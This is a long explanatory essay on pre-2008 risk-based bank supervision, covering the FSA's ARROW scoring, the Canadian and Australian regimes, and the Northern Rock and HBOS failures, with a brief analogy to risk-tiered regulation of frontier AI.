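# Risk-based bank supervision before the 2008 crisis and what it means for frontier AI

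## Banks, supervisors and the crisis of 2007 to 2009

Bank supervision is the continuing oversight of individual banks by public officials, who have access to each bank's internal information and some discretion over how to respond. In the years before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, supervisors in Britain and elsewhere took a risk-based approach. They scored each firm by how likely it was to fail and how much harm its failure would do, then sent their staff to the firms with the highest scores. Some of the banks that failed in the crisis had been scored as fairly safe. The method also assessed each firm separately, so it gave no warning that many would fail from the same cause.

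### How a bank fails

A bank's balance sheet lists what the bank owns (its assets, mostly loans) and where the money came from. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, describes the main sources. Retail deposits are households' current and savings accounts. Wholesale funding is money the bank borrows from institutions such as pension funds and other banks. Capital is the bank's own funds, meaning what shareholders put in plus the profits the bank has kept. Unlike the other two, it never has to be repaid. Capital is a source of funding, not money set aside, although people often speak of banks "holding" it.

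Here is a very small bank:

| What the bank owns | £ | Where the money came from | £ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 10 | Retail deposits | 60 |
| Loans | 90 | Wholesale funding | 36 |
| | | Capital | 4 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

Suppose borrowers default on £4 of the loans and the bank recovers nothing. Its assets are now worth £96, but it still owes depositors and wholesale lenders £96. The shareholders therefore bear the whole loss, and the bank's capital falls from 4% of assets to zero. If the bank loses another pound, it will owe more than it owns and be insolvent.

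Real banks before the crisis had about this little capital. A chart in *Unit 8 Economic dynamics*, from CORE Econ's economics textbook, shows that the debt of UK banks was around 95% of their assets from 1980 to 2005 and above 97% in the late 2000s. For American investment banks, which trade securities and advise companies instead of taking ordinary deposits, debt reached nearly 98% of assets. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government and reported in January 2011, calculated that by one measure the five largest of these investment banks had $1 of capital for every $40 of assets. A fall of less than 3% in the value of those assets would have wiped out the capital of any of the five.

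Banks plan for some bad loans. In an example from Farag and colleagues, a bank lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to default, so it charges everyone a little over 5% interest to break even. Capital is meant to cover losses beyond the expected ones. Those are much harder to estimate, partly because a bank may underestimate the chance of many borrowers defaulting at the same time.

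A bank can also fail with its capital intact, by running out of cash. Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones. A depositor can ask for her money back today, but the mortgage it funded is repaid over 25 years. The *Turner Review* (2009), an inquiry into the crisis by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's single financial supervisor until 2013, states that no bank could repay everybody if they all wanted their money back on the date their contracts allow. Liquidity is a bank's ability to make its payments as they fall due, out of cash or assets it can sell quickly for close to their full price.

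Even if all the small bank's loans are good, its wholesale lenders may get nervous and decline to renew their £36. The bank has £10 in cash and bonds, so it must raise the other £26 by selling loans quickly, and buyers who know it is desperate will not pay full price. If they pay £26 for loans worth £30, the bank can repay its lenders but loses £4, which was all its capital. Running out of cash and running out of capital are distinct ways of failing, but the first easily leads to the second. The second can also lead to the first, since a rumour that a bank is short of capital is a good reason to stop lending to it.

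Wholesale lenders are quicker than households to withdraw their money. Deposit insurance, which in the UK covered £85,000 per person at each bank when Farag and colleagues wrote, gives most savers little reason to study their bank's accounts. Wholesale lenders without such protection watch closely, and they can shorten their loans or decline to renew them. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, lenders to American mortgage companies shortened their loans in early 2007, some to a single day. A company with one-day loans has to keep its lenders' confidence every day to stay funded.

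Securitisation turns loans into securities that investors can trade. A lender pools thousands of mortgages and sells claims on the borrowers' repayments, usually in slices. The junior slice absorbs the first losses, so the senior slice could look very safe even when the borrowers were risky. Many of the pools held subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit histories or little money for a down payment. Securitisation was supposed to spread losses thinly across pension funds, insurers and other investors far from the original lender. The FSA found that this had mostly not happened. Other banks' trading desks had bought the securities, sellers had kept part of the risk through side contracts, and firms had pledged the securities as collateral for short-term borrowing. Banks had also set up separate vehicles, off their own balance sheets, to buy mortgage securities with short-term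 money. At their height these vehicles financed more than $400 billion of mortgage-related assets with very little capital, according to Money and Banking's *Looking Back* (2017), a retrospective on the start of the crisis. The vast majority of the losses fell on heavily indebted banks and similar firms.

### Rules, and officials who watch particular firms

Regulation sets the rules that banks must follow. In supervision, officials work out a particular bank's main risks, judge how well its managers control them, and require changes where the controls are inadequate. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* says both are needed because no set of rules can anticipate every risk or every way of mismanaging one. For example, a bank might follow every rule and still depend on lenders who could all withdraw their money in the same week, a risk that probably only someone examining that bank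 would notice.

The standard capital rule can miss a lot of risk. Regulators multiply each asset by a risk weight, which is low for safe assets and high for risky ones, and require capital in proportion to the total. If the small bank's cash and bonds have a weight of zero and its loans a weight of 50%, its £90 of loans count as £45. Its £4 of capital is then almost 9% of risk-weighted assets, compared with 4% of unweighted assets. The higher figure is an accurate measure of the bank's strength only if 50% is the right weight. The FSA found that from about 2003 many banks' ratio of unweighted assets to capital rose significantly, while the risk-adjusted measures showed no such rise.

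According to Farag and colleagues, banks need close supervision because governments tend to rescue them. Banks run the payments system and supply credit, so the public expects the government to support them in a crisis. Bankers who expect this support take more risk than they otherwise would, and lenders who expect it do not restrain them. Supervision is meant to limit that risk-taking. This does not require officials to prevent every failure, and the UK supervisor that took over from the FSA in 2013 said that it did not aim to. Some banks will fail, but they should do so without interrupting services that others need.

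Supervisors who accept that some firms may fail have to decide which failures to work hardest to prevent, because there are always more banks than examiners can study in depth. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Federal Reserve 101* (2025), more than 200 institutions are under examination in its district, which is one of twelve. The banks that the Federal Reserve supervises range from community lenders with less than $10 billion in assets to firms with well over $100 billion. Nobody seriously proposes dividing examiners' time equally among banks, since a small-town lender would then get as much scrutiny as a bank whose collapse could stop a country's payments. To set priorities, the FSA used a scoring framework called ARROW, which rated each firm's impact (the harm its failure would do) and probability (how likely that failure was).

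Rationing of this kind makes sense if each firm's own risk is the right basis for it, which was already disputed before the crisis. *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (Borio, 2003), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, distinguished two views of supervision. The microprudential view aims to keep individual firms sound, while the macroprudential view aims to keep the whole system stable, so a firm's troubles matter to the extent that they add to a general collapse with real costs for the economy. In Borio's deliberately stark contrast, correlations between firms and their common exposures are "irrelevant" on the first view and "important" on the second.

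Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is practically zero. If all ten hold the same kind of mortgage and would fail only if those mortgages went bad, the chance is 1%. An examiner who assessed each bank separately and correctly would give the same ten scores in both cases.

Borio also worried about how banks respond to rising danger. It is prudent for one bank to sell assets and tighten its lending, but if every bank does so at once, prices fall, borrowers struggle, and each bank may end up worse off than if none had done so. A supervisor who checks only that each bank is acting prudently would approve of every step. Supervisors in practice did more than this. Borio noted that they often matched their attention to a firm's size and complexity and routinely looked at shared exposures.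 But they generally set their standards firm by firm.

### August 2007 to October 2008

American house prices more than doubled between 1998 and 2006, according to Weinberg's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*. Then they fell, and subprime borrowers began to default in large numbers. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could not value the mortgage securities in them. Lenders could not tell who else held bad securities, so they cut back lending to anyone who might. The European Central Bank injected €95 billion into the banking system the same day, according to Money and Banking's timeline. In September savers queued outside Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank that had relied on wholesale funding.

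*Over the Cliff* (Mishkin, 2010) describes the American rescues, which began in March 2008. The investment bank Bear Stearns lost its short-term funding, and JPMorgan Chase bought it after the Federal Reserve agreed to take on $30 billion of its assets. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with over $600 billion in assets, found no buyer and filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. A day later the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed over $400 billion of securities against mortgage losses. Investors fled money market funds, which had been lending to banks, and banks stopped trusting one another. On 3 October Congress passed a $700 billion programme that the Treasury used to put capital into banks. Benefits Canada's list of the crisis's key dates records that Britain unveiled its own bank rescue on 8 October, the day six central banks cut interest rates together.

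Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that all but one of the large American firms under pressure that autumn had been at serious risk of failing, according to the commission's *Crisis and Panic*. US output fell by 4.3% from peak to trough, according to Weinberg, and unemployment more than doubled, to 10%.

Accounts of the crisis differ somewhat on its underlying cause. Money and Banking argued that the shortage of capital mattered much more than the shortage of liquid assets, because central banks' lending could have contained the panic if firms had been able to bear their losses. That seems right for the crisis as a whole, but it fits Northern Rock less well. The FSA attributed that bank's failure to a loss of funding, with no solvency problem evident at the time.

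The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission judged the supervisors more harshly. Officials had kept rating institutions as safe and sound while trouble mounted, and had often downgraded them only just before they collapsed. They believed that risk had been spread out when it had become concentrated. The Commission also concluded that regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it, which suggests a lack of will as much as a flawed method. If lack of will was the only problem, better risk scoring would not have helped much. But even a determined supervisor will not act if they are mistaken about where the risk lies, and that part of the failure was due to the method.

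### The question for AI

Governments now have a similar shortage of attention in regulating artificial intelligence. They also ration scrutiny by assessed risk, with rules that sort models, uses and developers into risk tiers, each with a fixed set of duties. Some of the heaviest duties fall on the companies that train frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that can write, program and answer questions across many subjects, and is among the most capable of its time. As companies train better models, a frontier model may become ordinary within a few years.

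These rules may share the weakness of the bank supervisors' scores. They might place a dangerous system in a low tier, just as supervisors ranked some fragile banks low on their lists. Even if every system is in the right tier, hundreds of products could depend on the same few models and fail on the same day.

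## 1997 to 2006: how supervisors scored firms

### Why regulators wanted scores

British supervisors turned to formal risk scores after Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in 1995. The Bank of England supervised banks at the time, and its reputation suffered. For *The Development of Risk Based Regulation in Financial Services*, Black (2004) interviewed senior regulators about what had gone wrong. They thought the Bank had been right to let Barings fail, but that it could not explain its own decisions leading up to the collapse. One official told her that the Bank could not have said how risky it considered Barings to be.

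The Bank began building a scoring system with the consultants Arthur Andersen, and the work moved to the FSA along with the Bank's supervisors. The FSA brought together nine regulators. Some of its staff had been visiting small building societies (mortgage lenders owned by their members) every six months, while others visited large insurance companies every three years. Managers needed a common measure to decide where to send people, or, as one of them put it, "how to compare apples, pears and Ford Cortinas". Some firms were bound to fail, so managers also wanted supervisors who had left one of them alone to be able to point to its low score in their defence. The FSA started rolling out the resulting system, ARROW, in 2003.

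Staff were scarce throughout British regulation. In 2004 the government asked the businessman Philip Hampton how to make inspections less burdensome without lowering standards. Hampton (2005), in *Reducing administrative burdens*, reported that the FSA had 808 supervisory staff for around 25,000 firms, or about thirty firms each. He found that the regulators he covered made more than 3 million inspections a year, many of them misdirected. One pet cemetery received eight visits a year from environmental inspectors. Local trading standards officers made over 70,000 visits to low-risk businesses in a year when they visited only 60% of high-risk ones.

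Hampton recommended that every regulator base its work on a comprehensive risk assessment and inspect nobody without a reason. He thought this could cut inspections by up to a third, though he wanted more inspections where regulators were missing necessary ones. He also wanted every scheme to keep a small element of random inspection, to test whether the risk assessments were right and to remind firms with good scores that they could still be inspected.

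Politicians were keener on the cuts. Gordon Brown, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, launched the government's plan in a May 2005 speech published by HM Treasury. He promised business leaders "not just a light touch but a limited touch", and said the government would look to apply the principle more widely to the FSA's work. He did not mention random inspections. Supervisors can use a risk score to justify sending more staff to a dangerous firm as easily as sending fewer to a safe one, but the FSA was hearing much more about sending fewer.

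### The parts of a scoring framework

Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, found five elements in the frameworks that regulators of finance, food and the environment had adopted. The regulator first sets its objectives, which determine what counts as a risk. It then decides on its risk appetite, or which failures it will tolerate and how many. It assesses how much harm each firm could do and how likely that harm is, and turns the assessment into a score or rank. Finally, it allocates inspectors, and often enforcement work, according to the scores.

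Scoring firms is less technical than it looks. Regulators choose which risks count, and Black and Baldwin observe that regulators' appetite for risk often depends on how much failure they expect politicians and the public to tolerate. A score can also hide the doubts of the person who chose it. Food inspectors see enough incidents to estimate probabilities from data, but a bank supervisor may go a whole career without seeing a large bank fail and so has to estimate the probability mostly by judgement.

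### How ARROW worked

Parliament had given the FSA four objectives: maintaining confidence in the financial system, promoting public understanding of it, protecting consumers and reducing financial crime. Financial stability was not a separate objective until 2010. The official report on the collapse of the British bank HBOS, by the Bank of England's regulatory arm and the Financial Conduct Authority, describes the FSA's formal role in stability as unclear. Supervisors using ARROW therefore judged how serious a bank's failure would be mainly by the damage it would do to confidence and customers.

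Supervisors began with impact. They calculated it mostly from figures firms had to report, which for a bank meant its total assets and deposits, and sorted firms into four bands from low to high. Under the first version of ARROW, according to Black, over 80% of firms fell into the low band and only 1% into the high one. Size was a convenient but rough proxy for harm. When the insurer HIH collapsed in Australia in 2001, builders across the country had to stop work because it had insured more than half of them, an effect that its total assets would not have predicted. The FSA also rated credit unions, which are small savings and loan cooperatives, as more important than their size warranted, because it knew they would need a lot of help with the new rules and had to justify the staff time.

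A firm's impact band largely determined how it was supervised. Low-impact firms had no individual risk assessment and dealt with the FSA through a call centre. They also received no random visits, a check that Hampton would soon recommend. According to *A Review under Section 12 of the Financial Services and Markets Act* (2007) by the National Audit Office, which audits UK public spending, the 1,000 largest firms each had a dedicated supervisor. HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, had a team of eight.

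For every firm above the low band, supervisors also estimated probability. They started from the inherent risks of the business, such as whom it lent to and how it funded itself. They then considered how well the firm's controls and managers contained those risks, and whether it had spare capital and liquidity. The remaining risk was the net probability. The final score depended heavily on supervisors' opinion of the firm's management. For example, a bank that lent heavily to property developers would start with a high inherent risk but could still get a modest score if supervisors thought well of its credit department.

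The first version of ARROW broke this judgement into 45 elements, and a supervisor scored each one. Software combined the scores cautiously, giving each group of elements the score of its worst member and treating "don't know" as a fairly high risk. Supervisors could override the result if they gave reasons, but they could also go back and change the scores without leaving a trace. Black reported that people inside the FSA worried some staff would make up their minds about a firm first and fill in the scores to match.

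A panel of senior managers then challenged the scores and compared them with those of similar firms. A director chaired the panel for major firms. The FSA sent its conclusions to the firm's chief executive and board in what supervisors called the ARROW letter, and the firm had to keep them confidential. The letter came with a Risk Mitigation Programme, which listed the actions needed to reduce the risks the FSA had found.

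Between assessments, high-impact firms were under "close and continuous" supervision, which consisted largely of planned meetings with senior managers rather than constant inspection. In these meetings, supervisors checked progress on the Risk Mitigation Programme and asked about new risks. A central department did the baseline monitoring. It checked every firm's regular returns, including those on capital and liquidity, and reported breaches to the firm's supervisors.

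The FSA also carried out thematic reviews, each examining one issue across many firms. When it was worried about precipice bonds, investments that could lose much of their value if share prices fell past a set point, it identified and visited firms that sold a lot of them. Every year it published an outlook on risks in the economy and the financial industry, which supervisors were meant to consider when scoring each firm. Black saw a danger that supervisors would simply attach the outlook to the file.

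The FSA revised the framework after three years. Devine (2006), in *Arrow II*, told insurers to expect a very different approach in assessments starting from March 2006, with more responsibility on firms. The revised version, ARROW II, was supposed to merge the FSA's separate frameworks, make better use of thematic work, and let managers move staff where they would make the most difference. According to the Bank of England's HBOS report, it led in practice to too much attention to process and too little to substance.

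### Multiplying impact by probability

Professional Adviser's *FSA explains Arrow risk framework* reports that the FSA described risk as the impact of a problem multiplied by its probability. The two banks below are invented, and their impact is in arbitrary units.

| | Large bank | Mid-sized bank |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of failure | 100 | 20 |
| Estimated chance of failure in a year | 1% | 10% |
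| Impact × probability | 1 | 2 |

The large bank would do five times as much harm if it failed, but the mid-sized bank has twice the score. In practice the FSA used broad bands as well as numbers, and it gave every high-impact firm, including the large bank, a minimum level of supervision. The score guided how much attention a firm received beyond that, so on these figures most of the extra attention should go to the mid-sized bank.

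That is sensible if the estimates are right, since the expected harm from the mid-sized bank is greater. But if the large bank's true chance of failure is 4%, its score should be 4, and it should get twice the mid-sized bank's attention instead of half. An error of three percentage points changes the large bank's score by 3 but the mid-sized bank's by only 0.6. Supervisors therefore needed their most accurate probability estimates for the largest firms, yet a low estimate gave them less reason to recheck it.

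Supervisors would have been slow to discover such errors from experience. A bank with a 4% chance of failing each year has about a two-in-three chance of going ten years without failing, if the risk stays constant. After a quiet decade, supervisors could not easily have told whether the right figure was 1% or 4%.

The scores changed how the FSA assigned its staff. By one estimate that Black collected, the FSA cut its banking supervision staff by 30 to 40% and increased its insurance staff correspondingly. An official said that supervisors had been spending too much time on small banks while large insurers were in much worse condition. The change was probably reasonable at the time, because falling share prices had badly weakened the insurers. Some officials thought it would have happened without ARROW. But it left fewer people supervising banks in the years when, as the FSA later found, banks'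 assets were growing much faster than their capital.

### A reward for cooperative firms

In 2006 the FSA introduced a "regulatory dividend", under which firms that cooperated with it and maintained effective governance and controls would get less intensive supervision. As part of this, the FSA made a particular effort to close items on the Risk Mitigation Programmes of the firms most receptive to its approach.

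Hampton had complained that few regulators let good performers earn lighter treatment. A decent argument for the policy was that firms would have a reason to pay for better controls if they knew this would bring fewer inspections. The regulator could then use the time it saved on firms that needed more help.

But a firm's helpfulness towards its supervisors is weak evidence about the quality of its loans. Supervisors had also already given the firm credit for good controls when they calculated its net probability. The dividend could reduce its supervision a second time because of the same favourable opinion of its managers, and if that opinion was wrong, both reductions were mistakes.

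The FSA had few independent ways to check what firms told it. According to the Bank of England's HBOS report, supervisors generally gave the actions in a Risk Mitigation Programme to the firm and asked it to confirm when it had finished. How thoroughly they followed up depended partly on how far they trusted the firm. The FSA had the legal power to commission reports from outside experts, such as accountants, but did so only 18 times in 2006/07 across all the firms it regulated, compared with 88 times in 2009/10, after the crisis.

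### Canada and Australia

Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), had a simpler system. It assessed the inherent risk of each of a firm's significant activities and the quality of the management controlling it, combined the results, and then considered the firm's capital and earnings. It did not score impact. A firm's size and complexity affected how much work OSFI put into assessing it, but the rating measured only how likely the firm was to get into trouble, so a large bank's rating did not combine judgements about its soundness and its importance.

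OSFI also recorded whether a firm's risk was rising or falling, which most regulators did not. It had five stages of intervention, from routine monitoring at Stage 0 to possibly taking control of a failing firm's assets at Stage 4. The direction of risk determined whether a firm with a moderate rating was put at Stage 0 or Stage 1 (early warning). Knowing the direction is useful in banking, where a fast-growing lender may report very few bad loans because most of its loans are new.

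The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) built its system after the failure of HIH, which left a shortfall of about A$5.5 billion. The APRA division responsible for large groups had assumed that such firms had good internal controls and could raise more capital, so it preferred to consult them rather than confront them. The Royal Commission into the collapse concluded that APRA had missed every opportunity to act on the warning signs during 2000 and 2001. APRA's managers decided that supervisors needed a better way to measure risk and less freedom to ignore the results.

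APRA's Probability and Impact Rating System deliberately gave bad scores extra weight. Supervisors scored risks from 0 to 4, and APRA raised the scores to the fourth power, so a 2 counted 16 times as much as a 1, and a 4 counted 256 times as much. Officials did this because they thought people tended to underestimate risk. One told Black that a supervisor who saw 16 low scores out of 18 would wrongly conclude that the firm was fine.

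A second system then set APRA's response. It had two outputs. The first was an index of how much attention the firm should get, calculated as the geometric average of its impact and probability (the square root of their product). This puts firms in the same order as multiplying the two numbers would, so APRA's index had the same weakness as the British formula. The second output was a supervisory stance, which APRA read off a grid:

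| Impact | Low probability | Lower medium | Upper medium | High | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Normal | Oversight | Mandated improvement | Restructure | Restructure |
| High | Normal | Oversight | Oversight | Mandated improvement | Restructure |
| Medium or low | Normal | Normal | Oversight | Mandated improvement | Restructure |

Supervisors visited a firm in "oversight" more often and examined it more closely. A firm in "mandated improvement" typically had 90 days to show how it would fix its problems, and APRA routinely required it to hold more capital. In "restructure", APRA pressed the firm to find a buyer or merger partner and could use its legal powers to remove senior managers. Supervisors could choose which tools to use but not a gentler stance, and only APRA's board could override the two toughest stances. As the grid shows, the largest firms reached each of the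 tougher stances at a lower probability of failure than small firms.

Australia and Britain were moving in opposite directions. One official told Black that APRA no longer relied on boards, actuaries and market discipline to keep large firms safe. Two years after she published, the FSA introduced a dividend that rewarded firms for governance it believed was good. ARROW also did not tie scores tightly to particular responses, so a British supervisor who found a serious risk had more freedom than an Australian one to settle for another meeting.

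The Australian grid still depended on the scores supervisors gave. Every firm in its first column received normal supervision, however large it was, so if supervisors wrongly gave an enormous bank a low probability of failure, it would automatically receive only routine supervision. Supervisors also had a new temptation to choose the stance they wanted and work backwards to the scores. APRA's managers knew about this and tried to control it by having panels review the ratings of the most important firms.

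### Where effort reduces the most risk

Even accurate scores do not show where a regulator's spending would reduce risk the most. Black and Baldwin illustrate this with two invented companies. Millco presents 80 units of risk. It has one site and well-organised managers who take advice, so £5,000 of enforcement work would cut its risk to 20. Scatterco presents 90 units, but it has many sites and disorganised managers who do not take advice, so the same £5,000 would cut its risk only to 70.

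A regulator that always goes to the riskiest firm will choose Scatterco and remove 20 units of risk. If it went to Millco instead, it would remove 60.

Black and Baldwin advise against building firms' willingness to change into the risk score. If stubborn firms got higher scores, the regulator would be drawn towards the places where its work achieves least, and if they got lower scores, firms would learn that resisting brings less scrutiny. It is better to assess risk and willingness to change separately, then decide openly how to balance them. Black and Baldwin admit that regulators often cannot predict how much risk an intervention will remove, particularly when the harm is rare. This is a serious limitation in banking, where nobody could have said with much confidence how far another month of examination would reduce a bank's chance of failing.

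The example exposes a tension in the FSA's dividend of lighter supervision for cooperative firms. A cooperative firm resembles Millco, in that its managers will probably act on what supervisors tell them. If the firm is safe, examining it closely achieves little. But if it has a hidden weakness, it may be the firm where a few more weeks of work would do the most good. The policy assumes that supervisors can already tell which kind of firm they are dealing with.

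### Praise from abroad and at home

Other regulators admired and copied these systems. According to Black and Baldwin, France and Colombia adopted versions of the FSA's model, Singapore drew on Canada's, and the Netherlands and Indonesia adapted Australia's. The British government legally required all UK regulators to use risk-based methods.

In April 2007 the National Audit Office reported that the FSA was highly regarded in Britain and internationally, and that other regulators increasingly saw its approach as a model. The auditors had some reservations. In their survey of FSA supervisors, nearly 80% thought the organisation usually identified the key risks, but only 46% thought it usually put its resources in the right places. The FSA's records also counted an hour of a director's time the same as an hour of a new graduate's. Still, the auditors were reassured when they compared three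 years of staff time with firms' risk ratings and found a fairly strong correlation. They concluded that the FSA appeared to be allocating its resources effectively.

That comparison showed that supervisors' time had followed the scores, but not whether the scores were right. The correlation was probably due in large part to the huge difference in size between the largest and smallest firms. Testing the scores would have required comparing them with actual failures. APRA's officials had made a similar point to Black in 2004, saying that their own system was too new, and the economy had been too calm, for anyone to know how well it worked.

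## 2005 to 2008: three British banks that the scores missed

Northern Rock, HBOS and the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) were all important enough to get the FSA's "close and continuous" supervision, and by October 2008 all three had needed rescue. The FSA failed differently with each. It thought Northern Rock was safe when the bank was fragile. It knew about most of HBOS's weaknesses years before they became dangerous, but stopped pressing the bank to fix them. At RBS, the FSA's rules and scores barely covered some of the worst risks, such as heavy short-term borrowing in foreign currencies.

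More careful analysis can correct a wrong score, but it helps much less when supervisors have the right information and do not act on it, or when nobody is looking for the risk.

### Northern Rock and the February 2006 review

Northern Rock, a mortgage bank in Newcastle, funded only about 12% of its growth in 2006 with savers' deposits. More than two-thirds of the funding came from mortgage-backed securities and covered bonds (bonds secured on mortgages that stay on the bank's balance sheet). John McFall, who chaired the House of Commons Treasury Committee, told BBC News (2008) that the bank had "only one well from which to drink". It needed investors to keep buying its securities and bonds.

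Investors stopped buying in August 2007. On the evening of 13 September, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency funding, and queues formed outside its branches the next day. It was the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times, according to the Treasury Committee's *The run on the Rock* (2008). The government had to guarantee the deposits to stop it, and took ownership of the bank in February 2008. Public guarantees eventually covered up to £51 billion of the bank's liabilities, according to the National Audit Office (2009). The Treasury Committee mainly blamed the directors and their "reckless business model", but it also concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty.

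The FSA's internal auditors then examined how it had supervised Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007, and the FSA published a summary in March 2008. The bank was in the high-impact band, so it should have had experienced bank supervisors. But *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports from the summary that until June 2006 it belonged to a department that mainly supervised insurers. It then moved to a team whose only other major firm was an insurance group. The FSA did not put it with other deposit-taking banks until February 2007. Three heads of department were responsible for it in just over two and a half years.

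In February 2006 a panel of FSA managers reviewed Northern Rock's risk assessment. *FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008) reports that the auditors could not fully establish what had happened, because staff had not kept formal records of key meetings beforehand. The supervisory team had proposed another full review in two years, but the managers chose three, which The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) described as the lightest treatment available. Northern Rock was also the only high-impact firm without a Risk Mitigation Programme. These decisions make sense only if the managers thought the bank was unlikely to fail.

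They had little evidence for that view. The FSA did not require supervisors to give the panel any developed financial analysis, so the team did not supply any. The auditors thought such analysis might have drawn attention to Northern Rock's ambitious growth targets, narrow profit margins and dependence on wholesale markets, particularly if the panel had seen other banks' figures alongside Northern Rock's. According to The CFO, the finance director's approaching retirement was one of the few matters the review picked out for follow-up.

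Extending the gap between reviews probably made little difference by itself, because on a two-year cycle the next full review would have fallen in February 2008, five months after the run. The lack of supervision between reviews did more damage. From January 2005 to 9 August 2007, the FSA held eight "close and continuous" meetings with Northern Rock: none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the 2007 meetings took place on a single day and two were by telephone. Over the same part of 2007, the five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings each.

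The auditors also found few records of the seven meetings, with agendas for five and a typed record of only part of one. They reported that the team had an "incomplete understanding" of close and continuous supervision and had not shown that it knew this included regularly reassessing the bank's risks. Supervisors made poor use of their few chances to correct their low assessment of Northern Rock's risk. As the bank's business became riskier in 2006 and 2007, they did not enter the new risks in the FSA's database, where a senior colleague might have noticed them.

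McFall accused the FSA of taking Northern Rock less seriously than bigger banks. Callum McCarthy, the FSA's chairman, denied it, according to Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock*. The FSA met Northern Rock less often than the largest banks, which supports McFall, although those banks had more businesses to discuss. Northern Rock was in the same impact band as those banks, but the FSA treated it as a much less important firm.

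In mid-2007 the FSA also granted Northern Rock a "Basel II waiver", which the Treasury Committee later examined. Under Basel II, a new international agreement on bank capital, the waiver let the bank calculate the risk weights on its loans with its own statistical models instead of standard figures. A mortgage lender with few defaults could expect low risk weights and so a lower capital requirement. The models estimated how much the bank might lose on its mortgages, but not the risk that it would lose its funding. In July, weeks before that funding dried up, Northern Rock announced a larger dividend.

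### Would better supervision have saved Northern Rock?

Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, accepted that its supervision of Northern Rock had fallen below an acceptable standard. He said it was "impossible to judge" whether this had affected the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). The FSA said in its press release that acceptable supervision would by no means necessarily have changed the outcome.

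This argument has some merit, because a bank that is already short of cash has great difficulty improving its position. Holding many meetings in the summer of 2007 would probably have achieved little. The FSA also had no liquidity standard that would have forced the bank to change its funding. According to Pollock, the auditors found that the FSA had assumed the Bank of England would always stop a bank from running out of cash in a crisis.

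But the panel met eighteen months before the markets froze. In that time Northern Rock could have slowed its growth, borrowed for longer periods or built up more assets that it could sell easily. The FSA did not try to make it do so. A supervisor who asked for this in 2006 would have had to argue with a profitable bank and might have lost, but even partial success would have left a smaller gap for the Bank of England to fill. Nobody can show that this would have prevented the run, but the chance of preventing it was better in 2006 than at any later time.

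The FSA's Board promised improvements in response to the audit but confirmed its support for the underlying approach. It repeated that a firm's own board and managers were primarily responsible for keeping it sound, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*. Supervisors had already relied on HBOS's managers in this way for several years.

### HBOS: known weaknesses and little action

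HBOS was formed in 2001, when the mortgage lender Halifax merged with Bank of Scotland. It took deposits, borrowed heavily in wholesale markets and lent the money to home buyers, companies and property developers. It had no exotic trading business to confuse its supervisors. *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), the official inquiry by the FCA and PRA, the two regulators that replaced the FSA, described it as "at root a simple bank". Its profits grew by at least 10% in every year but one up to 2006.

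HBOS looked well capitalised in June 2007, when its total capital was 12% of risk-weighted assets, far above the minimum. At the end of that year, its shareholders' equity was only about 3.3% of its unweighted assets. The 12% was higher because risk weights shrank the assets in the calculation and because total capital included more than shareholders' equity. Neither figure fully accounted for loans that HBOS had promised but not yet paid out.

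The FSA knew a good deal about what was wrong. Before the crisis it had identified:

- the risks in HBOS's lending on commercial property
- unusual procedures for approving corporate loans
- a lack of technical expertise among senior staff in the central risk department
- heavy reliance on wholesale funding
- controls that were not adequate for the bank's rapid growth overseas.

In 2004 the FSA used its legal powers to commission an independent report on HBOS's risk management from the accountants PwC. This was a sensible step. The list above nearly explains why the bank later failed.

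From late 2005, however, supervisors judged that HBOS's overall controls were good and that its relationship with the FSA was "open and cooperative", and generally better than those with most similar banks. Senior managers in the FSA division responsible for large retail groups also launched an initiative to concentrate on the most serious risks, so supervisors removed several items from HBOS's Risk Mitigation Programme. They kept discussing these items with the bank, but HBOS appears to have fixed the problems more slowly. Supervisors relied even more on its managers to say when the work was complete, and did little testing of their own.

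This made HBOS look better in the supervisors' records than it was. A supervisor who joined the team in 2006 would have seen a shorter list of outstanding problems and a favourable opinion of the bank's managers. The team manager changed three times after the start of 2005, which made this worse because the people who remembered why an item had been on the list were likely to have left the team.

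HBOS's own controls were too weak for the FSA to rely on them as it did, and when supervisors asked whether the bank was managing its risks, the people they asked often did not know. According to the FCA and PRA, a significant part of the corporate loan book had no risk rating or an out-of-date one. The bank's internal auditors had sometimes improved the grade in a report because managers promised to make changes. Only one of the twelve non-executive directors who served on the board between 2005 and the bank's failure had a background in banking, and he joined in May 2007.

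FSA managers were also reluctant to criticise a bank's strategy, because they worried that the FSA would look like a "shadow director", the term in British company law for someone who is not formally a director but whose instructions the directors usually follow. At HBOS, the strategy was to keep growing, and that was also the bank's main risk. The managers had some reason to be cautious, because an official who designs a bank's strategy will find it awkward to judge the results. But a supervisor can ask whether a strategy could survive the loss of wholesale funding without designing the strategy.

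Supervisors missed several chances to take a tougher approach to HBOS. In 2005 the bank ran a stress test to estimate how its commercial property lending would fare in bad conditions, and supervisors could have used it to press for a more rigorous view of those loans. They could have considered limiting the bank's growth as its wholesale borrowing rose. They might also have inferred from the corporate division's difficulty preparing for Basel II that its risk management was weak more generally.

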